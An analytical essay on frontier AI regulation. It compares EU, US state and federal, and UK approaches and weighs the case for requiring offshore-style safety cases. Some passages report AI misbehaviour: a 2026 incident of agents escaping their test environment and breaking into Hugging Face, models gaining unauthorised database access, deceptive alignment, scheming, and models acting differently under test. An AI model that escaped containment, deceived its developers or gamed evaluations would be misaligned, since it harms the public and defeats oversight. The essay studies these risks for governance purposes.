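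The Commission has strong powers after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to add safeguards. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine developers that refuse. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

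### The duty California rejected

California came close to enacting a goal-based duty for frontier models. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Courts would have decided afterwards what reasonable care had required. The bill also contained more specific duties, including to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut a model down completely.

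Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This criticism of the bill's threshold applies equally to the law he signed a year later.

### Frameworks that the state can enforce

That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). It applies in full to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the 10^26 threshold.

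A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and manages the risks of using a model internally. The developer must describe its "approach" to each topic, but the Act doesn't specify what a good approach would be.

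California's Act defines a catastrophic incident as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The Act doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident, so each developer sets its own limit in whatever terms it chooses. By contrast, HSE's limit for a single industrial site included a maximum yearly frequency for accidents with a similar death toll.

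This is self-regulation that the state can enforce. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing a model that has crossed its biological weapons threshold until certain safeguards are in place. If the developer releases the model without them, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If the developer first rewrites the framework to allow the release, it only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Act bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require the reasons to be strong.

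The arrangement also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a precise promise is easier to break than a general one. California still has to decide how much detail to expect, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026). The report describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while enabling government to check their claims. But the powers to check are limited. The state receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, and the Act protects employees who report dangers, but it gives no official a specific power to test a model. The Act places a heavy burden of proof on developers only in retaliation cases. Once a whistleblower shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

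The Act's fixed rules mostly cover paperwork and timing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Precise rules suit these matters because every company needs the same requirements, and those requirements don't depend on the technology.

The definition of a reportable incident is more likely to cause problems. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under the Act, if a break-in injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm, a developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause names only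 large ones.

### New York and Illinois

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute and revenue tests. Its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, with 24 hours for imminent danger. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, so New York, like California, considered a goal-based duty but adopted enforceable frameworks instead.

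Legislators in both states also considered compulsory outside checks but dropped them. Illinois kept them in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but will find it harder to fail a company that follows a poor one, unless the law sets a standard for the framework itself.

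*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends this general approach. Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a sound objection to prescriptive rules but not to goal-based duties, since a duty to take reasonable care would not have needed rewriting for each new generation of models.

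Colorado did enact such a duty, but for a different kind of harm. Its 2024 AI law, as first enacted, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

### Federal control without a published standard

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI, but the federal government has come closer than any state government to deciding which models companies may release. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order that would allow models with serious security implications to be released only once "proven safe". The June order created only a voluntary scheme, in which companies give the government access to models before release.

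On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. An October 2026 article in *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

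Officials acting this way can stop a model, as HSE can stop a platform. However, an offshore operator knows what its safety case must demonstrate and can prepare the evidence, whereas an AI developer facing a discretionary decision has no published test to meet. In October the White House and several leading companies added a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation.

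### What California may do next

On 18 November 2026, California's government published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also have to report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

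Most of this would need new legislation. The state has already passed two laws that could support it, one on organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a register of AI auditors. The baseline standards could be goal-based, for example setting the maximum acceptable chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, or prescriptive, for example listing the tests and filters every developer must use. Under either kind, developers would no longer decide alone what is acceptable. The shutdown power would partly revive an idea from SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

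### Britain's missing statute

Britain, where the offshore safety case originated, has no equivalent for AI. A 2023 white paper set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors, without a new statute. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee also complained that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Sectoral regulators are badly placed to fix this because they mostly deal with the hospital or bank that uses a model, not the company that trained it.

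Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the planned bill lapsed before it reached Parliament. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this was overstated. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but it is not banned from developing the model. Copyright law also doesn't address whether the finished model is safe. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan sounded more open to legislation and promised to "legislate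 wherever necessary".

The most detailed British proposals are in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has no statutory right of access to models, so it relies on developers' cooperation. Nobody has to provide evidence of safety before release, report serious incidents or submit to independent checks, and the government has no power to halt a deployment. Filling these gaps would give Britain most of the parts of an offshore-style regime.

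The first gap the committee lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. It says that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what harm is acceptable. That decision will be difficult because, as Rough (2026) points out in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would be goal-based in the Robens tradition. Unless its wording included a qualification like the 1974 Act's "so far as is reasonably practicable", a developer could be liable for harm that no affordable precaution would have prevented. The duty would also be difficult to enforce because most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China.

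On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and AI as a force for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He suggested that the independent experts doing the verification might work inside the AI companies. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which Britain would carry into its 2027 G20 presidency.

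## Should frontier developers have to make a safety case?

No statute in Europe or the United States requires a frontier developer to convince an official that a model is safe before releasing it. In 2024 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford think tank, proposed how such a requirement could work (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Developers would write a safety case for each of their riskiest models and have someone independent review it. The reviewer would treat the model as unsafe unless the safety case showed otherwise.

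In another 2024 paper, Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues called this way of placing the burden of proof "affirmative safety". They wanted regulators to set limits for certain risks and developers to show that they keep those risks below the limits. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. California's law lets a developer release a model that nobody has shown to be either safe or dangerous, provided the developer's own framework allows it. Under affirmative safety, the developer would have to wait until it could show that the risks were below the limits.

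Drawing on the theory of regulation, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommended starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them. They also argued that governments should urgently build up their own expertise and that the law should probably become more rule-based over time.

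The UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since drafted several partial examples. One is a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to do serious damage. Another, from 2025, is an argument that a company's controls would stop an AI agent inside the company if it tried to smuggle out data. Developers have also moved towards the idea. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory independent assessment and for evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

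The argument for requiring safety cases by law rests on four premises. The first is that developers know more than regulators and fixed rules would soon be outdated. The others are that someone can state an acceptable level of risk, that evidence can show a model's risk is below that level, and that someone independent can judge the safety case and reject it.

### Safety cases or precise rules

Buhl and colleagues list six conditions that favour safety cases over precise rules: experts don't know which precautions reliably work, rules are slow to change, developers know much more than the regulator, the activity is high-risk, the law covers few companies, and those companies can afford the cost. The researchers thought most of these conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI, but rated high risk only as "possible" because experts disagreed about it.

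The conditions seem to hold about as strongly two years later. The law would still cover few companies, since even Europe's lower compute threshold covers only about eighteen models by the CSIS estimates. Delays to Europe's technical standards support the worry that rules would come too slowly.

But a company that knows more than its regulator can also choose what the regulator sees. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise, so their proposal depends on regulators being better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible but not obvious. An inspector reading a safety case has to notice any hazard the company left out, which takes more understanding than checking a list for a missing fire pump. The offshore record offers some support, although HSE's inspectors found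 far more faults in engineering than in management systems, and a frontier developer's main weakness could be in either.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators keep replacing safety cases with precise rules as the frontier moves. Suppose several developers show that a certain filter reliably stops a model from helping with biological weapons. Once many companies can build equally capable models, the regulator could require the filter and reserve safety cases for models with new capabilities. This fits Kaplow's analysis of when a rule is worth writing.

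In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York object to a similar proposal from Clymer and colleagues. They say that a safety case should change with its system and that turning one into a fixed standard defeats its purpose. They are right about turning whole arguments into templates, but their objection has less force against a rule requiring one proven precaution. Britain's offshore regime, for example, kept its strict rule on emergency shutdown valves alongside safety cases. The greater difficulty is that people who want to misuse a model will study the required filter, a problem that doesn't arise with valves. A filter rule would therefore need frequent testing, and the regulator would have to be able to withdraw it quickly.

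### Who sets the limit

It is easy to write down a limit on risk, but two limits that both look reasonable can be far apart. In a sketch of what a safety case might contain, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. They offer this figure only as an illustration. HSE's limit for a single industrial site was a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more.

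At present developers mostly set their own risk limits, but Anthropic has proposed one for all of them. It has sent American lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model found to pose a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As reported, the test specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely. Any highly capable model poses some risk of such harm, so whoever applied the test would still have to choose a probability.

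There is a good reason for a government to choose the acceptable level of risk. A developer can limit only its own contribution, whereas a legislature can decide how much risk the public should bear from all frontier models together. If each of eighteen models independently had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 280 a year.

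Critics reply that nobody agrees on which harms to count. Feakins and colleagues point out that a model trained towards the wrong goal is a recognised hazard, and ask whether it counts as one only if it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Flattery that harms users psychologically would fall outside most definitions of catastrophe. These gaps are real, but a law can set a limit for some harms and leave others to different rules. Ministers decided what was tolerable at Canvey Island without waiting for general agreement on risk.

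A limit can also be relative. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the aim is for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An AI law could limit how much more a novice could do with the model than with tools already available. But each new model becomes one of those tools. If every developer compares its model with the previous one, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any model failing the test. To prevent this, the regulator would have to fix the baseline at a particular date.

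### What the evidence can support

Uncertainty about the probability makes the ALARP test very hard to apply. Suppose experts agree only that the yearly chance of a model causing an event that kills 1,000 people is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The expected deaths are:

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001 a year

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 a year

At £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £20,000 a year to remove the risk in the first case and £20 million in the second. It would have to hire a dedicated team of testers in the second case, but in the first the cost would be grossly disproportionate. HSE suggests a factor of only 2 for low risks to the public, so the gap between the two cases would be even wider than a thousandfold.

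This problem is worse for larger disasters. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human life, the severity would seem to be infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP test eases the problem. It is hard to see how, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. Under the test, developers would have to take every available precaution until somebody put a finite value on the loss.

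Self-driving cars are the closest precedent because they also depend on machine learning, and engineers cannot fully determine from the code what a trained system will do. Waymo, Google's sister company, published its approach to safety cases in 2023. As Buhl and colleagues note, a common objective in this industry is that the car be at least as safe as a human driver, which a company can measure. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving a fair comparison would need. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

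Less serious crashes, however, supply evidence much sooner. By 2025 Waymo's researchers had data on 56.7 million driverless miles, and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The same statistical method provides little reassurance about frontier AI. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years of operation without one, counted across all comparable models. Showing a chance below 1 in a million would take about 3 million years.

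Driving is also a bounded task. A company can restrict its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather, and a car in difficulty can usually stop. A general-purpose model's tasks are not bounded in this way. Buhl and colleagues think it virtually impossible to assess every way such a model could cause harm, and suggest that safety cases may have to cover specific applications instead of general release. Some users will also try to defeat the safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A model's test results are therefore weaker evidence of what it will do for a determined attacker than a car's record on a street is of how it will perform there in future.

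Developers therefore need other kinds of argument. Clymer and colleagues distinguished four: the model is incapable of the harm, outside controls would prevent it, the model can be trusted not to cause it, or other trustworthy AI systems have assessed the model as safe. Buhl and colleagues judged in 2024 that only arguments from incapability had reasonably established methods, and they expected these arguments to stop working as models improved.

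### What the York researchers would change

Feakins and colleagues think the existing examples of AI safety cases leave out much of the safety-case method. They mainly object that these cases mostly justify a model after its developer has built it, by reporting that tests found no sufficiently serious problems. They say an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument. In the AI examples, they found little comparable evidence about how developers chose training data, designed models or managed their staff. They also found mistakes in how the cases were constructed. One example supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

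They propose that the developer list hazards before development begins. The developer would then remove the hazards it can, reduce the others, record every decision in a log, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Their sample diagram covers help with weapons of mass destruction and "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. For each hazard, the developer would supply evidence from training, release and use.

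The developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, for instance, so to reduce the weapons hazard it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this method is imperfect, the developer then trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. It must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

This is a clear improvement on testing a finished model and then arguing that it is safe. A developer that thinks about hazards early can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is much easier than removing its effects later. The comparison with aircraft engines is limited, though, because engineers can predict fairly well how a thicker blade will behave, while AI researchers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the research group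 Apollo suggesting that training can cut a model's scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is useful evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

For the most capable models, then, a requirement to prove safety might in practice be a ban. Buhl and colleagues accept this, because they think a sufficiently dangerous system shouldn't be deployed if nobody can make an adequate safety case for it. Someone who thinks that the risks are small, or that many people would die because medical progress was delayed, will see the ban as a defect of the requirement. More research on safety cases won't settle that disagreement, because it is about who should bear the consequences of being wrong.

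### Who could refuse

The European Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. CSIS estimates that about eighteen models are above the EU threshold, which works out to two staff per model. HSE planned for about 400 offshore staff when there were 217 installations, or slightly under two each. The comparison is crude, because the CSIS estimate probably misses some models and the AI Office has other staff. The speed at which models change may be a bigger problem than staff numbers, because a developer may replace its best model within months, while a platform stands for decades and inspectors can learn its type.

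Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise but lacks the authority. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that its pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities and that it has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. But developers give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. A regulator that another government can shut out at short notice lacks the independence a safety case regime needs.

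The institute can't refuse a model either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. According to one peer, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models before their launch, and the company released them anyway. This is one politician's account, and a weakness in a safeguard does not by itself make a model too dangerous to release. But under an acceptance regime, Anthropic would have had to satisfy the regulator on that point before releasing the models.

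Legal powers would not be enough if the regulator trusted companies too readily. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted "principles-based" supervision. It also had thousands of pages of rules, but, as Lord Turner's review of the crisis later described, it largely assumed that a bank's managers could judge the risks of its business better than regulators could. This is very close to the premise that AI developers know best.

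In June 2007 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed. The bank then raised its dividend, and by September its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. The models covered the risk that borrowers would not repay, but the bank failed because it relied on money markets that had stopped lending to it. An internal FSA review in 2008 found that the regulator had assigned too few people to the bank and engaged with it too little. The next year Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

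The FSA's failure supports Schuett and colleagues in treating close oversight as a necessary part of their proposal. A government that adopted the principles at once but put off building the regulator would repeat the FSA's mistake. The failure doesn't show that precise rules would have worked better, since American banking supervision relied more on detailed rules and did not prevent the crisis either.

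Buhl and colleagues add that reviewing safety cases leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement, which makes undue favours easier to give and harder for the public to see. They suggest that regulators explain their decisions and submit to audits. They also suggest that a third party could write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, which would deal with Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither fact shows that a second document would fail to catch errors. The extra work would be manageable while the law covered only a handful of models.

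The need for an outside judge became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government how confident it was in developers' safety evaluations. One incident doesn't show how often developers' assurances fail, and an outside reviewer might have missed the weakness too. But OpenAI was wrong about whether its own test environment would contain the agents, which is a much narrower question than whether a model is safe for the public. The company also could no longer argue that those agents were incapable of a serious cyberattack.

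The agents did this damage during testing, so a safety case required only before release would have come too late. An offshore-style regime for AI would also need to require that the regulator accept a safety case before the most dangerous internal tests. The regulator would then have to judge the containment while the developer was still finding out what the model could do.
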